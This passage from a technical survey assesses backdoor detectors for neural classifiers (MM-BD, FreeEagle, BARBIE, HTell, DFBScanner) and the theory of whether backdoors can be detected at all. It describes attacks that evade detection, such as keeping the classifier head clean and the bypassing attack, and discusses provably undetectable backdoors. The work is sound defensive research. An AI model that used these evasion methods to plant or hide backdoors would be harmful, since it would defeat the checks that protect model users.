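| One pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Blended patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 100% |
| WaNet's warps | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 88% |
| Clean-label | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 76% |
| Input-aware | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 84% |
| Bpp | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 36% |

Six of the eight triggers made source pictures slightly less similar to the target class, yet the network still assigned the pictures to it. The evidence for the target must then have come from other features, as CSO requires. The other two triggers, input-aware and Bpp, more than doubled the similarity. Bpp was also the hardest to detect, which fits CSO's assumption, but input-aware triggers were easier to detect than clean-label ones despite much greater overlap with the target class. Similarity to the target is therefore only one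 influence on detection.

Yang and colleagues also designed a trigger to exploit the assumption. With dog as the target class, they took a 16 by 16 pixel picture of a dog's face and blended a random 8 by 8 piece of it into each poisoned picture. As they increased the blending strength from 0.2 to 0.8, the similarity of triggered pictures to dog pictures rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 similarity among dog pictures. MM-BD with CSO detected every attack at strengths up to 0.5 and 90% of those at 0.8.

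This is better than the linear argument suggests. One possible reason is that the network has to learn to respond more strongly to a small piece of a dog's face than to an entire cat. Ordinary pictures of dogs don't require such a strong response, so the backdoor may leave something extra in the network even if its trigger consists of dog features. The experiment covers only one target class, and at high strengths a person can see the dog's features in the poisoned pictures.

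The equivalent attack on text succeeded in all ten models, where using two strongly positive words as the trigger for the positive class hid the backdoor, as the previous section described. Li and colleagues point out that a filter for out-of-place words could remove both words from incoming reviews, though it would lower accuracy on clean text by 4%. The filter would protect a model in use but wouldn't help anyone certify the model beforehand.

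Attackers who control training can also make the internal features of triggered and clean pictures hard to tell apart. Yang and colleagues tested one such method, the bypassing attack. MM-BD detected none of the resulting backdoors, and MM-BD with CSO detected 40%. Yang and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains a network to lower the penalised margin directly, which is the counterpart of the attack that defeated MM-BD.

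### Clean pictures and the penalty weight

Unlike MM-BD, CSO needs clean pictures, but only a few. On CIFAR-10, five per class worked almost as well as ten. With one per class, the detector still caught 84% of one-to-one BadNets attacks, but it correctly identified clean networks as clean in 70% of runs, a lower rate than MM-BD achieved without any pictures.

The experiments used pictures from the networks' own training sets, which a defender normally doesn't have. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by blurring the pictures or changing their colours, and detection stayed between 94% and 96% for BadNets patches. Giving 30% of the pictures wrong labels reduced detection only to 90%. Pictures from a different camera or country might differ in ways these tests don't cover.

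The defender must also choose the penalty weight λ. If it is too small, the search keeps using ordinary features, and if it is too large, the search may sacrifice the trigger's contribution to the margin as well. Yang and colleagues aimed for a rough balance between the margin and the penalty, and tried other weights on one-to-one BadNets attacks:

| λ | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
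| Backdoored networks detected | 70% | 90% | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Clean networks passed | 84% | 90% | 96% | 96% | 90% |

At a value of 100, CSO made almost no difference to MM-BD. The choice mattered much less between 200 and 800, and 400 also worked on traffic signs and TinyImageNet. The right value depends on the scale of the detector's score, so Yang and colleagues used 0.1 for PT-RED and 0.01 for Neural Cleanse.

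Testing several weights in this way requires networks already known to be clean or backdoored. For language models, Li and colleagues create them from copies of the suspect model, as described earlier, but this adds 20 rounds of training for each model inspected.

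## FreeEagle, BARBIE and HTell: probing only the last layers

MM-BD changes an input image and follows the effect through the whole network. A detector can instead put artificial features directly into a later layer, and the network from that layer onward turns them into logits.

As in FeatureRE's search, the form of the trigger matters less when only the later layers are probed. Whatever the trigger looks like, these layers have to turn its features into a high logit for the target class. Probing them also takes less compute, because each calculation covers only part of the network. However, the later layers may look normal if the earlier ones implement the whole backdoor.

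### FreeEagle: one artificial feature vector per class

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *FreeEagle* that the later layers of a backdoored network must prioritize the trigger's features over those of the source class. Training does this partly by weakening the influence of the source class's features. The target class may therefore get a higher probability even without the trigger, although the difference can be as small as 0.01 compared with 0.00001.

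Real pictures vary too much to show such a small difference reliably. FreeEagle instead splits the network near the middle and creates a typical feature vector v for each class c. With h as the later layers, it solves:

minimise over v: ℓ(c, h(v)) + 0.005 · ‖v‖

The second term keeps the values in v small. FreeEagle feeds each class's vector into h and records the probabilities of all the other classes. It then calculates the average probability that each class gets from the other classes' vectors. With Q1 and Q3 as the first and third quartiles of these averages, the network's score is:

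(largest average − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1)

Suppose a clean network with nine classes has averages of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 8 thousandths. The quartiles are 2 and 4, so the score is (8 − 4) / 2 = 2. If a backdoor raises one of the 3s to 50, the upper quartile becomes 5 and the score rises to 45 / 3 = 15. A weaker backdoor that raises the 3 only to 7 lowers the score to 3 / 3 = 1, because the second high average raises the upper quartile to 5 while the maximum stays at 8.

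This can happen when a network has naturally similar classes, such as cats and dogs, which raise each other's probabilities. FreeEagle therefore measures how far the score lies above or below a typical clean value. Fu and colleagues set this value at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

On CIFAR-10, FreeEagle detected 98% of all-to-one patch attacks, 73% of blended attacks and 85% of attacks that used a photo filter. It also detected 71% to 74% of single-source attacks, which used cover images to limit the backdoor to its source class. Neural Cleanse detected at most 7% of these. FreeEagle's false positive rates were between 3% and 5%. However, the poisoning rates were high, at 20% of the training set for all-to-one attacks.

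Fu and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each kind of attack, using 30% of the clean networks and 30% of the networks with that attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this. With one threshold for all datasets, network designs and attacks, FreeEagle detected 65% of backdoored networks and flagged 4% of clean ones. The best competing method detected 33%.

### BARBIE: competition between classes

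Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, mix the feature vectors of two classes and measure which one dominates. Their relative competition score for classes b and k is:

RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which h((1 − β) · v_b + β · v_k) gives class k

Suppose h is linear, v_b puts b ahead of k by 6, and v_k puts k ahead of b by 2. In the mixture, b leads by 6 − 8β, so the prediction changes at β = 0.75. It takes three parts v_k to offset one part v_b, so v_b is the dominant vector.

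In a trial with real pictures, an all-to-one patch attack gave the target class an unusually high average score of 0.65. With input-aware triggers, each of which works on only one picture, the target class's average was unusually low, at 0.17. BARBIE therefore looks for deviations in both directions.

The detector itself uses no images. For each class, it creates an ordinary vector, much as FreeEagle does, and an "isolated" vector that also lowers the probabilities of the other classes. The ordinary vector of a target class mixes normal and backdoor features, and lowering the other classes' probabilities is meant to increase the backdoor's share. Without this extra condition, average detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 97% to 41%.

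For every pair of classes b and k, BARBIE combines the isolated vector of b with the ordinary vector of k. It then examines each score along with averages, differences and measures of spread and shape, a total of 127 indicators for ten classes. BARBIE uses clean networks to set a normal range for each indicator, widens that range somewhat, and raises an alarm if any indicator falls outside it.

In the main tests, BARBIE derived each set of ranges from 60 clean networks with the same task and design as the suspect, and needed no backdoored networks. It detected 84% to 100% of backdoored networks, depending on the attack and dataset, and flagged 0.3% to 3.7% of clean ones. Without the widening, it flagged 16% to 22% of clean networks. These tests used only one network design per dataset.

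Zhang and colleagues also tested FreeEagle on ResNet-50 networks with patch triggers. It detected 99% of these networks on CIFAR-100 and none on TinyImageNet, even with new thresholds.

### HTell: random vectors instead of a search

FreeEagle and BARBIE both optimise feature vectors for every class. HTell, the detector of Yu and colleagues, feeds random vectors into the head instead:

1. Pass 32 pictures of random noise through the earlier layers and record the range of the features that reach the head.
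2. If no feature is negative, draw N random vectors with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If features have both signs, draw the values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest absolute value recorded.
3. Feed the vectors into the head and compute p(n, i), the probability of class i for vector n.
4. Calculate the average probability of each class: r(i) = (1/N) · Σ p(n, i), summed over all N vectors.
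5. If the largest r(i) is above a threshold τ, flag the network and name class i as the suspected target.

HTell makes exceptions for particular designs. For PreactResNet-18, for example, it replaces the average with the square root of the sum of squared probabilities, which gives more weight to a few very confident answers. Detection also depends heavily on the choice of noise. HTell detected 99.1% of backdoored ResNet-18 networks with evenly spread noise values and 81.3% with normally distributed ones. For EfficientNet, the figures were 62.5% and 96.8%.

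Yu and colleagues explain the method with a linear head, in which class i has the logit w_i · h + b_i for a feature vector h. A trigger changes the features of a picture from h to h + δ. For the target t to beat class j by a margin Δ, the head must satisfy:

(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ

The clean features of a correctly classified picture of class j give j a higher score than t, so the trigger has to overcome that difference. Training can make this easier by lengthening w_t, changing some of its entries or raising b_t. Yu and colleagues argue that such changes tend to enlarge or distort the region of feature space that the head assigns to t, so more random vectors fall in it.

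A small change in the weights can have a large effect on the scores. Suppose the head receives 512 features and the target class's weights are on average 0.02 higher than another class's. Random feature values between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so the target's score is higher by 512 × 0.5 × 0.02 ≈ 5.1 on average. If the individual weight differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 across random vectors, so the target scores higher on practically every vector.

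In this example, HTell mostly measures the difference in average weight, not the size of the whole region. An older detector, DQ, compares the average weights directly. In a test on patch triggers, DQ detected all the backdoored GoogLeNet networks, but on CIFAR-10 it detected only one of 32 VGG-16 networks, whose heads have several layers. HTell detected all 32, which is a good reason to run the head instead of only inspecting its last weights.

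Training can satisfy the inequality without enlarging the target's region, by changing δ so that the earlier layers move triggered pictures into that region.

### DFBScanner: reading the last layer's weights

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* presents DFBScanner, which calculates up to 62 statistics from the last layer's weights and biases without running the network. The statistics include each class's average weight, the length of its weight vector, its bias and how far its weight vector points away from those of other classes.

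DFBScanner averages a selection of these statistics to give each class a score. It then uses cosine similarity to compare the list of scores with the average list for clean networks. If the similarity is too low, it flags the network and reports the class with the highest score.

In a test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, DFBScanner detected 97.17% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per network on an ordinary processor. Using several statistics was important because no single one identified the target class in more than 67% of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. DFBScanner was weaker on classifier heads with several layers. On a larger set of CIFAR-10 networks, it detected 80% of backdoors in VGG-16 and 66% in a small convolutional network.

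### The comparison on 1,582 networks

Yu and colleagues compared HTell with seven other detectors on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks. The networks were trained on four datasets, but 840 of the backdoored ones were traffic sign classifiers. A detection counts only if the detector identifies the correct target class, except for BARBIE, which does not name a target.

| Detector | Backdoored networks detected | Clean networks flagged | Average time per network |
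|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 98.96% | 1.72% | 12 milliseconds |
| BARBIE | 87.85% | 59.05% | 102 minutes |
| DQ | 57.78% | 15.51% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| FeatureRE | 44.0% | 11.64% | 201 minutes |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| FreeEagle | 35.04% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |

On a larger set of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. In the earlier example of a repository with 10 backdoored models among 1,000, HTell would flag nearly all ten along with about 17 clean models. MM-BD would find three or four and flag about 192 clean models.

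The difference was even larger for an attack called DFBA, which writes a backdoor directly into a network's weights without training on poisoned data. HTell detected all 64 of these networks, while MM-BD detected two. This would be expected if MM-BD depends on the network overfitting to a repeated trigger during training.

### Why MM-BD did so much worse than in its own paper

Wang and colleagues reported that MM-BD detected 91% of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and passed 87% of clean ones. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, it detected 32% of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and passed 74% of clean ones.

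Network design explains part of the gap. Wang and colleagues used one design per dataset. Yu and colleagues used seven each for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and in their tests with patch triggers on GTSRB, MM-BD detected 95% of backdoors in PreactResNet-18 but only 17.5% in GoogLeNet. The *ArcGen* results on ImageNet classifiers also varied widely with network design. But even on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the combination Wang and colleagues had used, MM-BD detected only eight of 32 patch attacks in one test and ten of 48 in another.

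MM-BD had detected every BadNets patch attack with nine source classes in its original CIFAR-10 tests, so newer attacks cannot explain those misses. The details of the patch seem to matter. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected all the networks backdoored with one patch except the GoogLeNet ones, but only four of 20 with another.

The comparison also had enough poisoned pictures, with a standard poisoning rate of 10%, well above the 1% to 4% in the original CIFAR-10 experiments. Yu and colleagues also varied the rate. On ResNet-18, MM-BD detected five of 16 networks at a rate of 1%, four at 5% and one at 10%. On ResNet-34, detections rose with the rate, from one to three to six.

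The alarm threshold can't explain the ResNet-18 result either. Wang and colleagues always used a p-value of 0.05, whereas Yu and colleagues tuned MM-BD's threshold for each combination of dataset and design. In the ResNet-18 test, MM-BD detected ten of 48 backdoored networks and flagged three of 20 clean ones, or 15%. Matching the original false positive rate of 13.3% would require a stricter threshold, which can't increase the number of detections, so MM-BD could have detected at most 21% of the backdoored networks at that rate. Poor tuning may still have contributed to other results, since MM-BD flagged 19 of 20 clean ResNet-50 networks.

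Training settings remain a plausible explanation that neither paper tested. Yu and colleagues trained most networks for 50 passes through the data using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. If a large margin comes from overfitting, it may depend on the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of training. Yang and colleagues found that strong ordinary features can hide a target class, and training settings may affect how strong those features are.

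MM-BD did well on all-to-one attacks in the CSO experiments, which suggests that its original results can be repeated under suitable conditions, although two of MM-BD's developers took part in those experiments. To settle the question, someone would need to train the same attacks under both sets of settings and run the same MM-BD code on all the networks.

Yu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome too, since they were presenting a rival detector. They used the official code for the older methods, but BARBIE and FreeEagle also did far worse than in the papers that introduced them. Yu and colleagues attribute BARBIE's poor results to the diversity of their clean networks, which they trained from scratch with different random seeds.

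A shortage of clean networks for calibration probably made this worse. Yu and colleagues had 150 for 20 combinations of dataset and design, an average of seven or eight each, while Zhang and colleagues had used 60. On any one indicator, a new clean network has a 2 in 8 chance of falling outside the range of seven reference networks, but only a 2 in 61 chance, or about 3%, with 60. BARBIE's widened ranges reduce this problem, but it checks more than a hundred indicators. When Yu and colleagues trained 40 additional clean classifiers to calibrate BARBIE in a separate test, it flagged only 10% of clean classifiers.

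*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* reports similar results for MM-BD, with 38.67% of backdoored networks detected and 21.43% of clean ones flagged. This is not an independent confirmation, because Yinbo Yu is the first author of both papers, the test sets are similar, and BARBIE's figures are identical in both even though the numbers of networks differ.

### Thresholds set from labelled networks

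HTell's 12 milliseconds do not include calibration. Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the noise distribution, the statistic and the threshold for each network design. They set each threshold to catch as many backdoored networks as possible while flagging fewer than 5% of clean ones. DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks.

HTell is therefore not unsupervised in the way MM-BD is. Someone who downloads a single classifier for an unusual task could run MM-BD but would have no threshold for HTell. The operator of a large repository could train reference networks once and use them to check thousands of uploads, but would have to train new ones for new designs.

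The thresholds did work on some unfamiliar attacks. Yu and colleagues tested HTell on DFBA and on two patch attacks designed to evade detection, without changing its settings. HTell detected 87 of the 88 networks with these patch attacks and flagged three of 88 clean ones.

Yu and colleagues also tested HTell on collections of networks where the defender has no trusted threshold. HTell ranked the networks by their strongest response, and the ranking was scored by average precision. For each backdoored network, this metric takes the share of networks ranked at or above it that are backdoored, then averages these shares. If the only two backdoored networks rank first and third, the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 83%.

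Collections ranged from 10 backdoored and 100 clean networks to 100 of each. Average precision was between 91% and 100% on CIFAR-10 and at least 99.5% on GTSRB. An operator can use the ranking to decide which networks to inspect first, but not when to stop inspecting. The ranking also requires many networks with the same task and design, which a person checking a single downloaded network does not have.

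### Clean-label and all-to-all attacks

HTell looks for one class with an unusually large response, so, like MM-BD, it has difficulty when several classes are targets. Clean-label attacks may not produce a single unusually large response either. For both cases, Yu and colleagues use a variant called HTell-SIM, which flags a network if the responses of all its classes, taken together, differ too much from the average responses of clean networks. HTell-SIM cannot identify the target classes.

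HTell-SIM detected 693 of 700 networks with all-to-all attacks and flagged eight of 210 clean ones, while BARBIE detected 592 and flagged 120 clean ones. On clean-label attacks, HTell-SIM detected 86 of 88 networks and flagged three of 30 clean ones. When an attack affects every class, comparing a network's classes with each other leaves no unaffected class as a baseline. Comparing the network with clean references avoids this problem, but the references must match its task and design.

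### Attackers who leave the head unchanged

An attacker who controls training and knows about HTell can keep the head of a clean network and train the backdoor into the earlier layers. This change reduced HTell's detection rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB. It barely affected the attack's success rate and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

When Yu and colleagues moved the probe to an earlier layer, detection rose to 92.1% and 89.3%. They don't report a false positive rate for the moved probe, so part of this recovery might have come with more false alarms. An attacker could also respond by leaving more of the later layers unchanged.

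Fu and colleagues chose a split near the middle of the network partly for this reason. In their tests, an attacker could hide from FreeEagle by making triggered pictures resemble the target class at the layer it inspects. At the tenth layer of GoogLeNet, this reduced detection to 44%, but the attack succeeded only about 5% of the time. It was evidently hard for the earlier layers alone to give triggered pictures the features of the target class.

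HTell did well in one case where the user had trained the head on clean data. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns pictures into features for other people's classifiers. Yu and colleagues trained new heads on such encoders, and HTell detected 119 of 120 backdoored classifiers without flagging any of 60 clean ones. This result does not follow directly from the argument that poisoned training enlarges a region in the head. Yu and colleagues had set the thresholds using other classifiers with the same two attacks, so HTell may have detected a different property of the backdoored encoders.

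## What theory says about detecting every backdoor

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. A better search or threshold could catch some of these, but others may be impossible for any detector to find. Theorists have studied whether one detector could in principle catch every backdoor.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, describe detection as a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether a training set of N examples is clean or poisoned. In a clean set, every example comes from a distribution P₀, which covers both pictures and labels. In a poisoned set, each example comes from the attacker's distribution P_b with probability γ, the poisoning rate, and otherwise from P₀. Someone trains a model on the set in the usual way, and the detector receives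 the model and some additional clean examples. The detector's error is the probability of guessing the coin toss wrong:

error = ½ × (share of backdoored models missed + share of clean models flagged)

Random guessing has an error of 50%. In the original CIFAR-10 tests, MM-BD's error was 11% overall and 18% for the attack it detected least often. A universal detector must keep its error below a fixed limit α for every permitted pair of P₀ and P_b, including pairs for attacks that nobody has tried yet, and it has no information about which P_b the attacker uses.

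If P_b were the same as P₀, there would be nothing to detect, so Pichler and colleagues permit only pairs that differ greatly. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance must be at least 1 − β for some small β. When β = 0.001, some event is at least 99.9 percentage points more likely under one distribution than under the other.

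Universal detection is provably impossible if the number of possible examples is infinite, even though this requirement should make detection easy. For any detector, permitted pairs can bring its error arbitrarily close to 50%. This holds even for a detector that sees the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly. A post-training detector has less information, so it cannot do better.

| What the detector receives | Can it be universal with infinitely many possible examples? |
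|---|---|
| The trained model and some clean examples | No |
| The training set and some clean examples | No |
| The training set and the exact clean distribution P₀ | No |
| The training set, P₀ and the attacker's distribution P_b | Yes, given enough poisoned examples |

A number game shows why knowing P_b matters so much. An honest supplier draws each number at random from a million possibilities. An attacker secretly picks 1,000 of these and draws only from them, which gives β = 0.001 and a poisoning rate of 100%. A detector given the attacker's 1,000 numbers needs only one draw. It outputs "attacker" if the number is on the list, and its error is 0.05%.

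A detector that doesn't know the list can only look for repeats. Ten draws from 1,000 numbers contain a repeat about 4% of the time. When they don't, they look like ten draws from the full million, because the attacker could have picked any 1,000 numbers. Averaged over all the lists the attacker could have picked, the error is at least about 48%, so at least one list produces an error that high. With 100 draws, counting repeats works well, because draws from the attacker's list contain a repeat 99% of the time and draws from the full million only 0.5% of the time.

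For a finite number of possible examples |X|, Pichler and colleagues prove that a universal detector with error α needs a training set of at least this size:

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)))

With a million possible numbers, β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the minimum is 40 examples. Pictures have far more possible values, so with the same β and α the minimum is about 10⁹⁴² examples for the handwritten digits of MNIST and about 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. Additional clean examples do not lower these minimums.

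### What the impossibility proof leaves out

The proof defines a backdoor very broadly. P_b can be any distribution far enough from P₀, and a model trained on the poisoned set need not respond to a trigger. Clean examples in the proof are drawn uniformly from all possible inputs, so nearly all of them are random noise, and the attacker's examples come from a random subset of the same inputs. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that catches every such change to the training data, which is a harder task than detecting every working backdoor in a classifier of natural images.

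Pichler and colleagues also give a small example in which the attack does change the classifier, using 150 points on a plane in two classes. The detector computes a number from each labelled point and tests whether these numbers follow the distribution expected for clean data. An attacker who knows the calculation replaces about half the points, shifting them and swapping their labels so that the distribution of the numbers stays the same. The boundary between the classes moves, but the test's p-value is 0.24, so the detector misses the attack. This attack defeats one family of detectors, requires knowledge of the exact detector, and uses a very high poisoning rate.

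### When universal detection is still possible

If the attacker's examples could never occur in clean data (β = 0), a detector that sees the training set and knows P₀ can flag any set that contains one. A picture of a 7 with the label 4 doesn't meet this condition, because people make labelling mistakes in clean data too.

A small number of possible examples also makes detection possible, because the detector can compare how often each one occurs with how often it should. Pichler and colleagues prove that this comparison achieves an error of α whenever:

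α > 2|X| · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

With ten possible examples, 50,000 training examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and β = 0.001, the right-hand side is below 0.1%. The required training set grows quickly with the number of possible examples. Iris, a small collection of flower measurements, has about 2.2 million possible records. For an error of 10%, the first theorem gives a minimum of 60 training examples. The second guarantees success only above about 44 trillion, even if the attacker controls all of them, and neither theorem settles the cases in between.

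Restricting the permitted distributions can also help. Suppose a method can learn from clean examples alone to recognise data from a different source, for all permitted pairs of distributions. Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector with the training set and enough clean examples can then do almost as well as one that knows P_b.

These cases do not show that a post-training detector could succeed, because the detector has access to the training set in all of them. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must rely on explicit or implicit assumptions about the attacker or the data. MM-BD, for example, assumes that the backdoor gives its target class an unusually large margin.

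### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attacker can hide a working backdoor from every detector at once. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

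They call a backdoor undetectable, relative to an honest training method, if every efficient test satisfies:

|share of backdoored models flagged − share of honest models flagged| is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter n, which the attacker can increase for larger models. "Negligible" means the difference eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. An efficient detector with a false positive rate of 5% would therefore have a true positive rate of almost exactly 5%.

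Goldwasser and colleagues prove different results for defenders with different access:

| What the defender has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Models from any training method | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and the training data | Random Fourier feature models | Certain problems on general lattices are hard, even for quantum computers |
| All weights and the training data | Simple ReLU networks with one random hidden layer | The planted clique problem is hard |

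A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, an attacker can backdoor any model so that no efficient test can detect the backdoor from the model's answers to queries. Detectors such as AEVA, which receive only class names, cannot catch these backdoors.

Part of the result also applies to defenders who see the weights. Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs. If MM-BD ran on a network with such a backdoor, its search would end at inputs where the backdoor has no effect, so the margins there would be no larger than the original network's. But a defender who inspects the weights may still see that someone has added a hidden mechanism, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim that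 this backdoor is undetectable in that case.

The results for the stronger defender, who has access to the weights, cover only two simple kinds of model. A random Fourier feature model has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, so training changes only the output layer. The even simpler ReLU network averages the outputs of its random hidden units and compares the average with a threshold. The backdoor in this network can force only one of the two possible answers.

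For both kinds, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even given access to all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. A client could therefore verify that the company ran the right program on the right data and still receive a backdoored model.

The assumption for random Fourier features concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of a lattice, and another is to find a full set of short steps between points in independent directions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient quantum algorithm solves both problems for all lattices, within a certain margin of error. The planted clique problem concerns random networks in which each pair of nodes has a 50% chance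 of being connected. The task is to tell whether someone has added connections to link every node in a hidden group to every other. The assumption is that this is infeasible when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes.

Deep image classifiers differ from both kinds of model because training normally changes the weights in all their layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers, but it compares the backdoored model with a clean copy whose weights contain added random noise.

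### The November 2026 lattice results

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than earlier methods. The algorithm could have undermined the random Fourier features result, which depends on lattice problems being hard for quantum computers.

The algorithm exploits the special algebraic properties of structured lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that these properties make cryptographic systems more efficient and that generic lattices lack them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. According to the panel, other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical basis for cryptography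 that uses unstructured lattices.

Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that the problems are hard for lattices in general, so an algorithm for some structured lattices does not invalidate their backdoor result. The new algorithm's running time also grows as n to a power proportional to log n when the other main size parameter, the rank, is fixed. This is faster than any fixed power of n, so the algorithm is not efficient in the sense meant in their assumption.

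The other two results do not depend on lattices. The query-access theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, and the ReLU theorem assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. CIRG did not discuss backdoors, but comparing the algorithm with the three assumptions shows that it affects none of them.

### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, question whether a backdoor differs in kind from other patterns a model learns. They study how to find poisoned data in a training set and argue mainly from examples.

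In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat". A cat in a hat is unusual but possible. ImageNet also contains patterns that work like triggers without any tampering. Adding a tennis ball to another picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect for the deer class in CIFAR-10.

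"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" concludes that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. The same reasoning applies to trained models. Suppose an attacker adds hats to 500 cat pictures, and an honest photographer happens to produce the same 500 pictures by dressing up cats. If the rest of the training data and the random numbers are also the same, training produces the same network in both cases, so no test of the network can reveal who supplied the pictures.

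Anyone could exploit the hat in either network, as with any intrinsic backdoor, so a defender may not need to know who supplied the pictures. Flagging the photographer's network is a false alarm only if the detector is meant to identify tampering. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument rules out a perfect detector of tampering, but common triggers may still be easy to recognise, because a defender can also make assumptions about real pictures. For example, a faint chessboard over every poisoned picture is not a natural feature of birds or trucks.

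Khaddaj and colleagues also examine the assumptions behind existing defences. Some defences rely on poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups in a network's internal features, and others rely on the trigger having a certain size or shape. A third group relies on the assumption that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones, which clean-label attacks can violate. Other defences rely on the clean data containing enough strong features that a model can learn well even when a few examples are ignored.

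Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as the change in a model's output on examples with that feature when the training set contains one more such example:

strength at k = (average output with k + 1 examples) − (average output with k examples)

The output here is the margin of the example's label. Suppose the average margin on pictures with a red square is −3 when the training set contains ten such pictures and −1 when it contains eleven. The red square then has a strength of 2 at k = 10. One more training picture with a patch of sky might change the average margin on sky pictures by only 0.01. The estimates of these averages for a red-square trigger came from 100,000 models trained on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 set.

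They defend the assumption by pointing out that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a more effective trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's trigger instead. MM-BD relies on the related idea that the trigger produces a larger margin than any class's ordinary features. But MM-BD measures the largest response in one trained network, while strength describes how quickly the response grows as examples are added, so a trigger that is strong by one measure could be weak by the other.

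### Worst cases and ordinary poisoning

An impossibility theorem about universal detection does not predict how often a detector will fail in practice. In the game with numbers, an attacker who always picks 1 to 1,000 is easy to catch because a detector can look for small numbers. The theorem guarantees only that some other choice of numbers would fool that detector. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific settings.

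MM-BD assumes that ordinary poisoning produces a large margin, even though the attacker doesn't need one. Its high detection rate in the original CIFAR-10 tests is therefore compatible with all three sets of theoretical results. Those results don't explain its much lower rate in Yu and colleagues' comparison, since many of the backdoors it missed there came from standard poisoning attacks.

Relying on backdoors to produce a large margin becomes less safe once attackers know about the detector. Pichler and colleagues argue that a fair evaluation should let the attacker adapt to the detector rather than the reverse. The MM-BD experiments showed that attackers who control training can remove the large margin.

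Less is known about what an attacker can achieve by poisoning alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that such backdoors are usually detectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces in a network's internal features. MM-BD was mainly designed to catch an attacker who can only insert pictures into a training set and needs the backdoor to work in a deep network. Neither Goldwasser and colleagues nor Pichler and colleagues prove anything about this attacker. Pichler and colleagues' theorem covers changes to the data that may produce no backdoor, while the attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs tampers with the model or its random numbers. Mixed-label poisoning shows that inserted pictures alone can make the trace much fainter, but it is not known whether they can always remove it while keeping the backdoor effective.
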